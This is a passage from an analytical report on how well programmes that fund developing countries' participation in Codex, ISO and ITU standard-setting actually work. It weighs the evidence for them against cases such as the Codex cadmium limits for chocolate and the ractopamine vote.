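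Other projects had less to do with writing standards. Ghana, Kyrgyzstan, Madagascar and Senegal, the first countries to receive support, used it to set up a website, write a national procedural manual, train members of their national Codex committees and put Codex standards into national law, according to Food Safety News' *Codex Trust Fund applications open for third round* (2018). Putting Codex standards into law may do more for consumers than any comment on a draft, but it doesn't influence what the standards contain.

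The fund's defenders could reply that three years is too short to expect changes in standards. A national committee set up in 2017 might agree its first serious position in 2019, and a standard reflecting that position might appear in 2024. Evaluators working at the end of a three-year project would record a website and a manual but miss the standard. This is a fair point, and a reason to go back several years after each project ended. Manuals and workshops are also not enough to show that the later result will follow, because a committee that meets twice and then lapses produces the same paperwork in its first year as one that lasts.

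The application process makes the second fund harder to evaluate than the first. Reviewers assessed each bid, which presumably favoured governments that were already keen on Codex work, so comparing the winners with all other eligible countries would overstate the fund's effect. Unsuccessful applicants would make a better comparison group, as would countries that won support in a later round. For 2016 and 2017, an evaluator could compare the four original recipients with the ten countries chosen in the second round, including Bhutan, Burkina Faso, Honduras, India and Rwanda, whose governments also wanted the money but did not yet have it. However, with only four original recipients, one energetic official in a country such as Ghana could determine the result.

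### The claim of greater participation

The second fund started 43 projects involving 62 countries, according to Codex Alimentarius' *Codex Trust Fund*. The page credits the projects with raising policymakers' awareness of Codex, which it says "translated into greater participation by low- and middle-income countries" in developing proposals for new work, presenting national positions and submitting data. These activities are much better evidence of influence than the number of people who travelled to meetings, but the page gives no figures for any of them, before or after the fund.

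The Codex Trust Fund's *Projects and impact* describes a monitoring framework with specific performance indicators, so some figures should exist, alongside case studies in which participants described their experiences. Even if the indicators clearly rose, the fund might not be the cause. Codex moved many of its meetings online during the Covid-19 pandemic, so nobody had to pay to travel to them. FAO's *CAC49 / The Codex family meets to adopt new texts, reflect* reports that in July 2026 the Commission's secretary, Sarah Cahill, said Codex had broadened participation in recent years "through new working modalities". If participation rose equally in countries with and without projects, the increase would be due more to online meetings than to the fund.

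"Low- and middle-income countries" include Brazil and China, whose governments can pay for their own delegations. The fund's recipients also varied in income. They included Kazakhstan, the Maldives and what is now North Macedonia, all of which the World Bank classes as upper-middle-income.

Because no numbers have been published, much of the case for the fund rests on country stories. In Burkina Faso, former contact point Sansan Cyrille Régis Kambire said that the country had "started to catch up with others when it comes to Codex". FAO's *CTF / Burkina Faso country story reveals significant impact from Trust Fund project* describes how training and workshops revived the national committee, with mentoring from more experienced African countries. It also reports that the committee played a significant role in developing several Codex texts, and highlights the benefits of a regional standard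 for unrefined shea butter, a trade in which many women work.

In that example, the second fund's project cannot have helped to write the shea butter standard. The standard's number, CXS 325R-2017, ends with the year of adoption, and Burkina Faso was among the countries selected for support from 2018. Burkina Faso may have worked on the standard earlier, perhaps with travel money from the first fund, and the project may have helped producers to apply it afterwards. Either would be worthwhile, but a reader of the story could easily conclude that the project had produced the standard.

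Bhutan's case is stronger evidence because the funded project came before the standards work. Bhutan joined a group project with India and Nepal in 2019, and the three countries later led the drafting of a standard for large cardamom. Dechen Wangmo, the Bhutanese official who chaired that work, told FAO's *CAC48 / Coming soon* that the project had given her country the knowledge and confidence to propose the standard. She is well placed to know, but she was also speaking for a government that had received the money, and the interviewer ended by asking for her message to donors. India's involvement also makes it harder to credit the project for the standard, because India is far larger and its officials have much more experience of Codex.

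In a more recent story, from April 2026, FAO credits the fund with helping the Maldives strengthen its food safety system and reports the adoption of the country's first Food Safety Act as a key achievement. The Act is a substantial result for the Maldives, but it is a change in national law and does not show whether the fund affected the content of international standards.

Stories like these can show that something is possible and suggest how it happened, which averages cannot. Burkina Faso's account, for example, shows that neighbouring countries did some of the teaching. A statistical study would need to allow for this, because if funded countries pass on what they have learned, unfunded ones improve too and the difference between them shrinks. But the fund's own sponsors chose which stories to publish, and they are unlikely to have included failures, such as a project whose trainees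 had all changed jobs a year later. A random sample of the 43 projects, including failures, would be more informative than twice as many success stories.

### Why the second fund closed

A lack of money halted much of the second fund's work before its 12 years were up. *WHO reveals hit to funding for scientific advice* (Food Safety News, 2025) reported that the fund had "serious financial constraints" by the middle of 2025. Some projects had finished with limited support, but no new ones could start, and several already running had to pause. In November, an FAO article on that month's Commission session said that the fund might have to be "restructured, changed, re-thought". Days later, the agricultural organisation CABI spoke of the fund's "impending closure" at a meeting of the Standards and Trade Development Facility (STDF), a partnership based at the WTO that pays for food safety and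 plant and animal health projects (STDF, 2026).

The fund was still active on 2 December 2025, when delegates from El Salvador, Guatemala, Kenya, Mali, Timor-Leste and Zambia were attending a workshop organised with South Korea's food ministry. Codex now writes about it in the past tense and notes that it "was fully reliant on donor funding". It was planned to run for 12 years, until the end of 2027. These accounts link the closure to a shortage of donations at a time when governments were cutting aid in general and the United States and Argentina were withdrawing from WHO. None of them links it to a poor evaluation.

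The fund has no apparent replacement. At the November meeting, FAO said that the STDF could not take over because the Codex fund had the specific purpose of strengthening national Codex institutions. The STDF was also short of money, with $2.7 million pledged towards a 2026 budget of $7.1 million. When the Commission met in July 2026, FAO's Director-General, Qu Dongyu, promised to help low- and middle-income countries build the capacity to implement Codex standards, but such help comes after the committee has decided what a standard requires.

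The budget cuts also affected the scientific panels that use countries' data. Because of WHO's financial constraints, the joint expert committee on food additives, which also assesses contaminants, covered only arsenic at its October 2025 meeting. It postponed a planned evaluation of dioxins, and a meeting on veterinary drug residues was also postponed. In July 2025, East African Community officials had met in Zanzibar to learn how to train others to generate and submit data for Codex standards. A country that submits data after such training may now wait longer for an assessment.

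The closure offers a cleaner test than the graduations did, because donors' budgets determined when the money stopped, rather than recipients' activity or income. Some countries were halfway through a project when funding paused, while others had already finished. If national committees can keep going on their own once established, the countries that finished should continue to send comments and data at about the same rate, while those cut off midway fall behind. A drop in both groups would be harder to interpret, because fewer scientific evaluations are under way and countries therefore have fewer occasions to submit data, whatever they have learned.

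## Reports on ISO twinning and sponsorship and on ITU fellowships

In ISO's twinning scheme, an experienced national standards body, the lead partner, trains a less experienced one, the twinned partner, by sharing committee work with it. The scheme needs no central fund like the one that ran short of money at Codex. ITU spends money on delegates' travel but expects them to bring written proposals to the meetings they attend. Both schemes are meant to achieve more than attendance, although most of the figures in the two organisations' reports are counts of people, meetings and awards.

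### What the twinned partners do

Twinning takes four forms. In guidance published in 2019, ISO divided the work as follows.

| Form | Lead partner | Twinned partner |
|---|---|---|
| Participating members | Gives notice of each vote, explains how the committee works, advises on forming a national position | Takes an active part in the committee and shares information about its votes and positions |
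| Convenors | Trains the partner to lead meetings and build consensus | Follows particular drafts, convenes some meetings, helps with documents |
| Chairs | Gives the same training for a whole committee | Serves as vice-chair, follows particular projects, chairs some meetings |
| Secretariats | Trains the partner to run a committee's business | Helps to prepare meetings and documents and to manage projects |

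In the three forms that involve a leadership post, the lead partner keeps ultimate responsibility for that post. The two bodies sign an agreement, write a plan with indicators of progress, and meet every quarter.

Of the leadership posts that can be twinned, the convenor's is closest to the drafting. ISO describes convenor twinning as the least costly form of leadership twinning and a good place to start, while secretariat twinning takes the most staff time. In the solar lantern example, a twinned convenor would be present when the experts agreed on a test at 25 °C. Since a convenor must set aside her national position, her country would need a second expert, with laboratory results, to argue for 40 °C.

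### Who qualifies

ISO's *Revised requirements and process for Twinning* (2018) suggests that in a secretariat twinning, the lead partner should hold at least five committee secretariats and the twinned partner fewer than five. The suggested threshold is also five for chairs and convenors, and 100 committees for participating members.

These thresholds do not depend on a country's income. Estonia, a high-income country on 110 committees in 2025, would qualify for training as a participating member if it held only observer status on 11 of them. Egypt, a lower-middle-income country on 379 committees, could probably train others. A count of twinnings therefore can't show how many poorer countries took part unless it is broken down by income.

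The least prepared standards bodies are unlikely to enter a twinning arrangement. A prospective twinned partner first assesses itself against a list that includes expertise in the subject, good English, a working national committee and money for travel. ISO advises a body that falls short to spend up to a year as an observer and get some training. Twinning also requires full ISO membership, except in a pilot scheme for twinning between participating members, so Lesotho, a correspondent member, could enter only through the pilot.

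These filters are sensible because a mentor can do little for a partner who cannot follow the discussion. But they also give twinned bodies a head start, which an evaluator would have to account for.

### Sponsorship and the cost of travel

Twinning does not oblige the lead partner to pay for anything. In its guidance, ISO lists lack of travel money as a barrier and advises the twinned partner to raise it early, since the lead partner may help or the two may have to look for funding elsewhere.

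Sponsorship, in which ISO, a donor or another country pays a delegate's fare, can fill this gap. Morikawa and Morrison listed sponsored travel among ISO's programmes in 2004. France, for example, paid for Moroccan delegates to attend the water services committee. A delegate may need both schemes, because one who is only sponsored can arrive unprepared and one who is only twinned may be unable to travel. An evaluation of either scheme should therefore record whether a country also had the other. If twinning works only for bodies that can afford to travel, an average across all twinned bodies would make it look weak when the problem was that some couldn't pay the fare.

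### Whose position the twinned partner takes

ISO's rules forbid proxy voting, and neither partner in a twinning may expect the other's support. But when both are participating members, the lead partner alerts the other to each vote and shares information about its own position. A new standards body with no experts at home could easily start voting as its lead partner does. Its recorded activity would rise, but the richer country would gain the extra influence.

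Ballot records could help to detect this. Suppose two bodies voted the same way on 60 of 100 ballots before their twinning and on 85 of 100 during it. The junior partner may have begun to copy the lead partner, or it may have come to understand the same technical arguments. Ballots on which the lead partner voted against the majority would be more revealing, because agreement is unremarkable when nearly everyone votes yes. Written comments would also be more revealing, since a junior partner that sends in tests from its own laboratories is doing more than following the lead partner.

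### After five years

A twinning lasts at most five years and cannot be renewed. When it ends, ISO removes the shared role from its directory, and the lead partner carries on alone unless it chooses to step down. The twinned partner does not inherit the post. If the lead partner wants to give up a secretariat, the committee can pass a resolution supporting the twinned partner, but the decision is made by either the parent committee or ISO's Technical Management Board, which oversees all the committees.

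ISO's stated aim is for the twinned country to be able to participate independently afterwards. But a national standards body may spend five years learning to run a secretariat and then find that none is vacant. Counting only the partners that took over their mentor's post would miss a country that used its training to win a different one. A better measure would be whether the country held any comparable post, on any committee, within a few years.

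Enough time has passed to check. The current rules took effect on 14 June 2018, so the earliest twinnings under them reached their time limit in 2023. Earlier twinnings had to end by May 2020 or their fifth anniversary, whichever came later.

A body without a twinning partner can ask ISO to find one, and the request lapses if no suitable partner comes forward within six months. Bodies whose requests lapsed can serve as a comparison group, because they had also assessed themselves as ready and wanted the training. If they went on to hold as many posts as the twinned bodies, the twinning probably made little difference. The comparison would be imperfect, since lead partners may pass over weaker candidates, and there may be too few cases for firm conclusions.

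### ISO's own account of twinning

ISO acknowledged in 2019 that the number of twinnings was "relatively low" and suggested that it had not promoted the idea enough. It called many of the projects successful without giving a number or explaining what counted as success. Some participants reported poor communication between partners, weak English or computer skills, different attitudes to meetings and deadlines, and a lack of money.

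They also reported staff turnover, which may be the most damaging problem for a scheme built on learning by doing. If the one official who shared the convenor's work leaves in the fourth year, her organization loses most of what she learned. ISO recommends that both partners name the people involved at the start and that the trainees then train their colleagues.

ISO's brochure *Twinning is winning* quotes Prudence Asamoah-Bonti of the Ghana Standards Authority, which had twinned with the Dutch standards body. She said her organisation's project management skills had "improved a lot" and that it had learned how to run national committees. Ghana is a lower-middle-income country, and it would need these skills to influence a standard. But she named no standard that had changed, and a brochure meant to recruit new partners was unlikely to quote a disappointed one.

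ISO has more systematic records. The partners, the committee's participating members and the ISO staff member responsible for the committee must each assess every twinning once a year. If nobody reports a problem, ISO files the form and the arrangement continues. The assessments should show whether a twinned chair runs meetings well, but they are less likely to show whether the chair's country got a test method changed, because the rules require only indicators of participation and leadership. ISO will give its members details of confirmed twinnings on request, so a national body could compile a list of partners and look up what each did next.

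### How ITU's programme works

ITU's Bridging the Standardization Gap programme combines grants, training, regional meetings, remote access and language services. Japan's communications ministry helps to pay for it.

The grants are fellowships open to delegates from developing and least developed countries. According to the programme's web page, ITU's *Bridging the Standardization Gap*, partial fellowships cover either travel or a daily living allowance. The delegate's government must have met its financial obligations to ITU and must approve the application. If the fellowship covers only travel to Geneva, the ministry must still pay for the hotel, which is one of the more expensive parts of the trip.

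ITU holds online "contribution clinics" a week or two before the deadline for written proposals, while delegates can still shape a text, to coach members on preparing and submitting their proposals. Other sessions, held during study group meetings, introduce newcomers to the group's leaders and working methods. By February 2020, over 600 delegates from 74 countries had taken hands-on training, according to ITU's *Update on Bridging the Standardization Gap activities* (2020). An online course on working methods had drawn 824 enrolments and led to 382 certificates. In the first three months of 2025, sessions held alongside study group meetings attracted 288 people.

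ITU's 26 regional groups let neighbouring countries agree on a proposal before it goes to the full study group. Every region has a group attached to Study Group 3, which deals with telecommunications tariffs and economics, but no region has one for Study Group 15, which covers transport networks such as optical fibre. Neighbouring countries can therefore form regional positions most easily on policy questions, where a single government can already block a text.

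Many of the groups meet rarely. ITU (2025) lists meetings of only eight groups from July 2024 to May 2025, and some of those meetings were joint. The period was unusual because ITU held its four-yearly standards assembly in October 2024 and then reorganised some study groups. Even so, the number of groups is a poor guide to how much preparation they do.

Delegates can follow many meetings online. ITU (2024) recorded 68,734 connections to electronic meetings in 2023, down from 87,302 in 2021, but did not separate them by country income group.

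Interpretation into the official languages is normally available only at closing plenary sessions, where study groups take most of their decisions. A French-speaking delegate from Mali may therefore have to argue over a draft in English before hearing the final decision in French. Machine translation of meeting documents and automatic captions reduce the problem, but improvising a reply in another language is still much harder than reading a translated draft.

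### Fellowships awarded and refused

ITU awarded 444 fellowships in its 2013–2016 study period, or 111 a year. From January 2022 to June 2024 it awarded 318, or about 127 a year, which was 42 per cent of the 763 requested. In the first four months of 2025 it granted 71 of 162 requests, a similar share.

The table shows where the 71 fellowships went, alongside the number of regional groups.

| Region | Fellowships, January–April 2025 | Regional groups |
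|---|---|---|
| Africa | 32 | 8 |
| Arab States | 16 | 5 |
| Former Soviet region | 8 | 4 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 7 | 3 |
| Americas | 7 | 5 |
| Europe | 1 | 1 |

Africa received 45 per cent of the awards, but the total number was still small for a large organisation. Nine study groups met in those four months, so even if all the fellowships had been for study group meetings, each group would have averaged about eight funded delegates worldwide.

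Some fellowships also go unused. Between December 2022 and March 2023, ITU granted 73 fellowships, some of them for remote attendance, and delegates used 60 of the 73 (ITU, 2023). Visa problems, late approval at home or the costs that ITU does not cover could explain why the other 13 went unused.

As at Codex, unsuccessful applicants would make a useful comparison group. ITU left 445 requests unfunded between January 2022 and June 2024. Suppose participant lists showed that the applicant attended anyway in 178 of those cases, or 40 per cent. If the same share of the 318 awards, about 127, went to people who would have come without a grant, the programme added about 191 attendances.

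However, ITU tries to choose the stronger applicants, who may be more likely to find other funding. If they are, the true number would be lower. ITU also balances awards by country, region and gender, so some applicants win or lose for reasons unrelated to their ability. Comparing applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost would therefore reduce the bias. The same comparison would work for written proposals and for changes to the text.

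### Paying for contributions

In 2020 ITU expected every fellow to submit a contribution to the meeting their grant paid for them to attend. Its current selection criteria include contributions submitted, along with professional background, language skills, leadership potential and long-term commitment to ITU's work.

Under the rule, fewer funded delegates should arrive without their own proposal, but the number of contributions also becomes a poor measure of the programme's success. If 20 fellows each write a paper because the grant requires it, contributions rise by 20 even if the study group notes every paper and changes nothing. The selection criteria also favour people who were already writing proposals and would probably have continued without a fellowship.

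ITU reported in 2020 that contributions from developing countries had risen significantly since 2017. Some of the rise may have come from China, whose companies join ITU in large numbers without needing fellowships. Of the 29 companies and other organisations that became full sector members between January 2022 and September 2024, six were Chinese companies.

In one recent set of documents, the number of contributions from developing countries depends heavily on how that category is defined. ITU's *Agenda, document allocation and work plan (Geneva, 26-30 January 2026)* (2026) lists 30 contributions to its standardisation advisory group, which oversees working methods and priorities. At least 11 had an author from a developing country in the broad sense, and Chinese organisations wrote or co-wrote seven of those. Two came from South Africa and one from Iran, both upper-middle-income countries.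 The only contribution involving a poorer country was a paper Sudan submitted jointly with Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom.

The advisory group does not write technical standards, and the shares might be quite different in a study group with an active African regional group. But a table of contributions to this meeting would put the "developing country" share at more than a third, while poorer countries made about 3 per cent of the total.

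The Sudanese paper and both South African papers were about participation in meetings. South Africa wanted ITU to revise its guidelines on remote participation so that developing countries could play a larger role in plenary sessions. Four of the 30 papers concerned those guidelines, so how remote delegates should take part in decisions was evidently still in dispute.

### Vice-chairs who did not attend

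ITU appoints study group chairs and vice-chairs partly to represent regions, and its action plan encourages the election of more candidates from developing countries. These posts count as evidence at the third level, office. However, ITU's 2025 report lists 21 absences of vice-chairs from study group meetings between July 2024 and April 2025. By the World Bank's income groups, 13 of the absences were of vice-chairs from poorer countries, including Rwanda, Zambia, Ghana and Uzbekistan. Seven were of vice-chairs from upper-middle-income countries, and one was of a vice-chair from Kuwait.

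The list is not evidence that vice-chairs from countries in these income groups are less diligent. One absentee was on maternity leave, and these countries may hold a large share of the vice-chair posts, which would also raise their share of absences. But, as the list shows, a count of officeholders by country can include people who missed the meeting at which their study group approved its texts. In such cases, paying for an officeholder's travel might do more than funding another newcomer's fellowship.

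### The same diagnosis in 2022 and 2024

ITU's members acknowledge in a background recital of *Resolution 44* (2024), which governs the programme, that developing countries' participation in study groups has grown. But they describe it as "often limited to the final approval and implementation stages" instead of the preparation of proposals in working groups. *Resolution 44* (2022) contains the same recital, word for word.

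The repetition is only weak evidence that nothing changed in between. Assemblies keep most of a resolution's text from one version to the next, and delegates may have seen no reason to spend time on a background clause. ITU also attached no figures to the clause. But the 2024 assembly did revise other parts of the resolution, so governments that wanted to record their progress had an opportunity to update this one.

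A country that takes part mainly in final approval can gain more influence at ITU than at ISO, because a government that threatens to block a text with policy implications may win a concession. Countries that join late have much less bargaining power on most technical texts, and in either case being able to block a text does not replace being able to write one.

ITU's support does not always match this diagnosis. Contribution clinics and regional groups help countries before the text is settled, but language interpretation is most reliable at the closing plenary, the stage that developing countries already reach.

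### What each organisation measures

The records that ISO and ITU describe can be set against the five levels of evidence.

| Level | ISO twinning | ITU programme |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Attendance | Committee memberships, used to decide who qualifies | Fellowships, training attendance, online connections |
| 2. Activity | Yearly assessments, with indicators that the partners choose | Contributions submitted |
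| 3. Office | Shared posts, which ISO deletes from its directory at the end | Posts by region, and absences of vice-chairs |
| 4. Requested change | No required indicator | No specified indicator |
| 5. Attributable change | No required indicator | A general promise to measure effectiveness |

The promise in the last row comes from Resolution 44. Its action plan calls for indicators that accurately measure the "results and the level of effectiveness" of ITU's efforts, and for statistics on developing countries' involvement. The 2022 version contained the same promise. The 2024 version added a request for annual progress reports to the advisory group. These reports will help only if they cover more than the number of people trained.

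On 14 August 2026, ITU (2026) announced an evaluation of the programme and invited participation. A questionnaire to former fellows could show whether the grants arrived in time and whether the training was useful. It would be a poor measure of the fellows' influence, because they have reason to praise a programme they may apply to again, and few people can reliably say what a committee would have decided without them.

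ITU already holds better material. An evaluator could trace a sample of fellows' contributions through the editor's successive drafts to the approved Recommendation. If a fellow from Zambia proposed a measurement method and the final text includes it, that is a requested change. Interviews with the editor and with delegates who opposed the proposal could then help establish whether someone else would have proposed it. Doing the same for papers by unsuccessful applicants would come close to measuring attributable change.

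### Letting a committee review the drafts

The World Bank's 2025 report on standards described progress in widening participation as slow. It raised objections to quotas for leadership posts and to new funds, and proposed instead that ISO's committee on developing country matters review draft standards.

Experience elsewhere gives both objections some support. ITU's absent vice-chairs show that a country can hold a post without using it, and a quota could produce more such cases. The second Codex fund ran short of donations. Neither example is conclusive, since a quota could come with a travel budget and a new fund could draw on membership fees.

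ISO has about 780 technical committees and subcommittees, and no low-income country can staff more than a fraction of them. A small central review team could read drafts for dozens of countries without having to travel. In the lantern example, the team could point out that a test at 25 °C doesn't reflect conditions in the places where people most need solar lanterns, and ask a laboratory in one hot country to run the tests for all the countries it serves.

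A review would be more useful at the proposal stage, when it could still widen the scope, than during the enquiry ballot, after the experts had settled the numbers. Reviewers who waited for the committee draft might miss their best opportunity, because committees can now skip that stage. Officials in a general committee are also unlikely to have the technical knowledge to review drafts on hundreds of subjects, so they would have to choose a few and recruit experts for each.

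Developing countries also disagree with one another. Testing lanterns at a higher temperature would suit a country that imports them but could raise costs for manufacturers in China. If the reviewers had to agree on a single position, the larger economies might dominate the review much as rich countries dominate the committees. Publishing separate comments from poorer countries would keep their requests from being lost in a compromise.

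The proposal would be unusually easy to test because ISO could not review every draft at once. It could list 60 suitable drafts, choose 30 by lottery for review, and let the others proceed as usual. Independent engineers who did not know which drafts had been reviewed could then judge whether each published standard covered conditions common in poorer countries. If 12 of the reviewed standards did so and only four of the others, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. Nor could it be due to keener governments having applied for help, since the drafts were chosen by lottery.

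## Case studies of food standards

Counts of fellowships and twinnings give little information about the text of any standard. The history of a Codex limit can show more directly who influenced it, because the limit is a single number and committees record who proposed it, who objected and what the Commission adopted.

### How Codex arrives at a number

Work on cadmium, a toxic metal that cocoa trees take up from the soil, followed the usual sequence. Countries measure cadmium in food samples and send the results to an international database, GEMS/Food. Scientists on the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA) combine these measurements with data on what people eat to estimate intake and judge whether it is a health concern. One or more countries then lead an electronic working group that drafts a maximum level, the highest concentration allowed in a food. The Codex committee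 on contaminants debates the draft, and the Commission decides whether to adopt it.

Cadmium is an unintended contaminant in chocolate, so a committee has to weigh the health benefit of a lower limit against the amount of food that would fail it. Suppose the database holds 1,000 chocolate samples, 900 made from beans grown in low-cadmium soil and 100 from a country with volcanic soil. A proposed limit would exclude 1 per cent of the 900 and 40 per cent of the 100, or 49 samples. A committee willing to accept a 5 per cent failure rate would find this limit reasonable, although it would exclude two fifths of one country's chocolate. If that country had sent no samples, the failure rate would appear to be 1 per cent, and its delegate would have no figures to show the problem.

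*Options for enhancing developing country participation in Codex and IPPC activities*, a study for FAO by Slorach, Kedera and colleagues that included visits to ten developing countries, found that developing countries far outnumber developed ones at the meetings that adopt standards. They play a much smaller part in what the study calls "decision shaping", partly because developed countries supply most of the data and most of the experts who assess it. The obstacles included a lack of well-equipped laboratories and of specialists with time to serve on expert groups. Some countries also believed that committees disregarded written comments from members who did not attend. If they were right, a travel grant could help even a country that had already sent in its evidence.

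An objection without data may gain a country some time. In 2013 several developing countries complained that the measurements behind draft limits for lead in fruit juices and canned fruit and vegetables were few and geographically unrepresentative. According to the US Department of Agriculture's *Delegate's Report* (2013), the Commission therefore held the limits back from final adoption, but the objectors had to commit to sending data within a year. Countries without a working laboratory had only postponed the limits, because they could not produce the data needed to try to change them.

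Delegations can also use figures on diet to change a limit, and these are cheaper to collect than laboratory results. The Fish Site's *New Proposed Maximum Levels of Fumonisins in Maize* reports that African delegations refused to support a level of 5,000 micrograms per kilogram for fumonisins, which are toxins from mould, pointing out that people in most parts of Africa eat 400 to 500 grams of maize a day. Someone who eats 450 grams of maize at the proposed limit takes in 2,250 micrograms, nine times as much as someone who eats 50 grams. The committee settled on 4,000 micrograms per kilogram for raw grain and 2,000 for flour and meal. This is evidence at the fourth level, a requested change, although other members may also have wanted a lower figure.

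Proposals can also fail because of poor data. In June 2025 the contaminants committee dropped a proposed limit of 10 micrograms per kilogram for aflatoxins, another group of mould toxins, in ready-to-eat peanuts. India had led the drafting with the United States. The nut industry's international council (INC) had opposed the limit because of gaps in the data, and the committee acknowledged errors in collecting them, according to INC's *Committee discontinues work towards ML for total aflatoxins in ready-to-eat peanuts* (2025). NEPAD, the African Union's development agency, had said that the issue affected many African countries and that it was time to resolve it.

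### Cadmium in chocolate

In January 2012, Latin American and Caribbean members of Codex objected to a European Union plan to limit cadmium in cocoa products. The International Cocoa Organization's *Presence of Cadmium for Chocolate and Cocoa-Derived Products* (2019), a set of slides, gives Ecuador's account of what they did next. In March, Colombia asked the contaminants committee to add cadmium to the list of substances for JECFA to evaluate. In November, 20 cocoa-producing countries formed a regional group to prepare data for JECFA.

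JECFA published its findings in June 2013, using data that some of these countries had submitted. It said its estimate of cadmium intake among people who eat a lot of cocoa was probably too high and that the intake was not a concern. Ecuador still wanted a Codex limit, because without one the stricter rules of individual markets could threaten developing countries' exports. In 2014 the committee agreed to start work. Ecuador led the drafting group, Ghana and Brazil were co-chairs, and 31 countries and seven observers took part.

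The EU adopted its own limits in the same year. *Contaminant Standards for Cocoa Exports* (Mitchell, 2021), an industry analyst's article sharply critical of the EU, says the EU refused to support any Codex level above its own. In 2019, members agreed on a compromise of 0.3 milligrams per kilogram (mg/kg) for low-cocoa chocolate, but the EU objected at the final step and the Codex Commission sent the proposal back to the committee.

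The committee approved the same figure again in 2021. According to SG Network's *New cadmium levels in chocolate proposed at Codex meeting* (2021), the EU, Norway and Egypt opposed it, and Switzerland opposed a level of 0.7 mg/kg for chocolate with more cocoa. The dissenters wanted 0.1 and 0.3 mg/kg, arguing that children's low body weight makes them more vulnerable. Food Safety News' *Cadmium in chocolate limits put forward in Codex meeting* (2021) reports that these are also the EU's limits. The Commission still adopted the compromise that November.

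| Cocoa solids | Codex limit, mg/kg | Year adopted | EU limit, mg/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 0.3 | 2021 | 0.1 |
| 30% to under 50% | 0.7 | 2021 | 0.3 |
| 50% to under 70% | 0.8 | 2018 | 0.8 |
| 70% and over | 0.9 | 2018 | 0.8 |

The Codex and EU cadmium limits for dark chocolate hardly differ, and the Codex Commission settled its two dark chocolate limits first. The producing countries made their gains in the lower-cocoa categories, where the Codex limits are two to three times the EU's. *Establishment of Maximum Levels for Cadmium in Chocolates and Cocoa-derived Products* (Brisco, 2021) reports that their drafting group was considering 0.6 to 0.7 mg/kg for the 30 to 50 per cent category in March 2021. The limit adopted was 0.7 mg/kg. In the lowest category, the producing countries accepted a lower limit than they wanted. Mitchell estimates that about 12 per cent of some Latin American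 exports would fail a limit of 0.3 mg/kg, against nearly 40 per cent at 0.1 mg/kg.

The EU's case was stronger than Mitchell allows. JECFA later estimated that cocoa products supply 0.1 to 5.9 per cent of the cadmium in people's diets, with the highest shares mainly in Europe and North America. FAO explains that JECFA assumed a food contains the same amount of cadmium everywhere. A European child whose chocolate all comes from South American beans takes in more cadmium than this assumption implies, and JECFA recognised that cocoa was a more significant source for such children.

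This is strong evidence of influence if the test is whether a text changed against the wishes of a powerful member, and it clearly reaches the fourth level. But the countries responsible were mostly not poor. The World Bank classes Ecuador, Colombia, Peru and Brazil as upper-middle-income, which leaves Ghana as the only poorer country among the leaders of the drafting group. These countries also had a powerful ally in the United States, which Ecuador's slides list among their supporters.

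Cocoa producers also did not all want the same thing. Côte d'Ivoire and Madagascar joined Colombia, Ecuador and Peru in raising concerns about the EU limits at the WTO in 2017. But when the Commission adopted a separate limit for cocoa powder in 2022, Food Safety News reported that Cameroon disagreed with it, as did the EU, Norway, Switzerland and Russia. The drafting group had been considering limits of 2.0 to 3.0 mg/kg. A country whose beans contain little cadmium has no commercial reason to want a high limit and may gain from a strict one.

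Participation funding had at most a supporting role. The first Codex Trust Fund was still paying for travel when Colombia made its request and Ecuador began drafting, so it may have covered some of the trips. Slorach and colleagues also report that US money paid for Latin American and Caribbean officials to attend preparatory meetings, and they describe coordination in that region as effective. Such support could well have helped 20 countries organise a joint submission, but it would be hard to show that they needed it, because their exporters stood to lose a large market and would have had good reason to pay.

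The best-documented donor project started too late to influence the Codex limits for chocolate. STDF's *Improving Capacity Building and Knowledge Sharing to Support Management of Cadmium Levels* (2025) gives a starting date of 1 February 2022, more than two months after the Commission had finished its work on them. The project could in principle have contributed to the cocoa powder limit, but it had only about three months to do so. FAO's *Cocoa powder containing or declaring 100% total cocoa solids ready for consumption* (2021) had asked countries for measurements in December 2021, and the committee sent a limit to the Commission for adoption the following May. The project's main purpose was to help growers manage cadmium, and its full title ends with the words "for Export to the EU", according to *Joint* (Burstow, 2025), an independent assessment of this project and another in Colombia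 and Ecuador. After ten years of work at Codex, exporters still had to meet the stricter European limits.

The Codex limits may have more effect outside the EU. Mitchell notes that Egypt, Switzerland and Turkey were adopting the EU's levels while there was no international standard, and that Israel and the Gulf states had proposed to do the same. In a 2024 survey of Codex members, reported in Food Safety News' *Codex survey shows overall support but areas to improve*, low- and middle-income countries used Codex texts more than high-income countries, which tended to use them selectively and often as secondary references. A limit won at Codex is therefore most likely to change the law in countries that buy less chocolate than Europe.

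### The ractopamine vote

Ractopamine is a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner. Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* explains that the United States, Brazil and Canada had trade interests in an international residue limit because it would make import bans easier to challenge at the WTO. The EU and China banned the drug on their own farms and did not want to import meat from animals treated with it. Draft limits reached the last step of the Codex procedure in 2008 and stayed there for four years.

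Because farmers choose to use a veterinary drug, JECFA starts from an acceptable daily intake, the amount a person can consume every day for life without appreciable risk. For ractopamine, it had set this at no more than one microgram per kilogram of body weight, or 60 micrograms for a 60-kilogram adult. The draft limit for muscle meat was 10 micrograms per kilogram, so that adult would need to eat six kilograms of muscle meat a day to reach the acceptable intake. Residues are higher in some organs, so the dispute focused on offal.

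China submitted at least four studies of ractopamine residues in organs, according to *Codex focus on science in ractopamine debate* (Shih, 2012), a *Taipei Times* article based on Codex documents. JECFA reviewed the studies, estimated that people would take in about half of the acceptable amount, and left the limits unchanged. China's laboratory work led to a new scientific review, whereas Kenya, which also wanted more research on lungs, hearts and intestines, could only ask for somebody to do it.

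In 2010 the Commission accepted its chair's proposal to try mediation through a group of 11 members that included Ghana, South Africa and Tunisia. The group met several times but failed to agree, and at the 2011 session the United States called for a vote on the limits. Members first voted on whether to hold that vote and decided against it by 68 to 59, with nine abstentions, according to the official account reproduced by the University of Reading (2011).

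A year later, Ghana asked for a vote. According to USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012), members then voted 92 to 41 to vote in secret, 68 to 64 to proceed, and 69 to 67 to adopt the limits. WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* confirms the final count and adds that seven members abstained.

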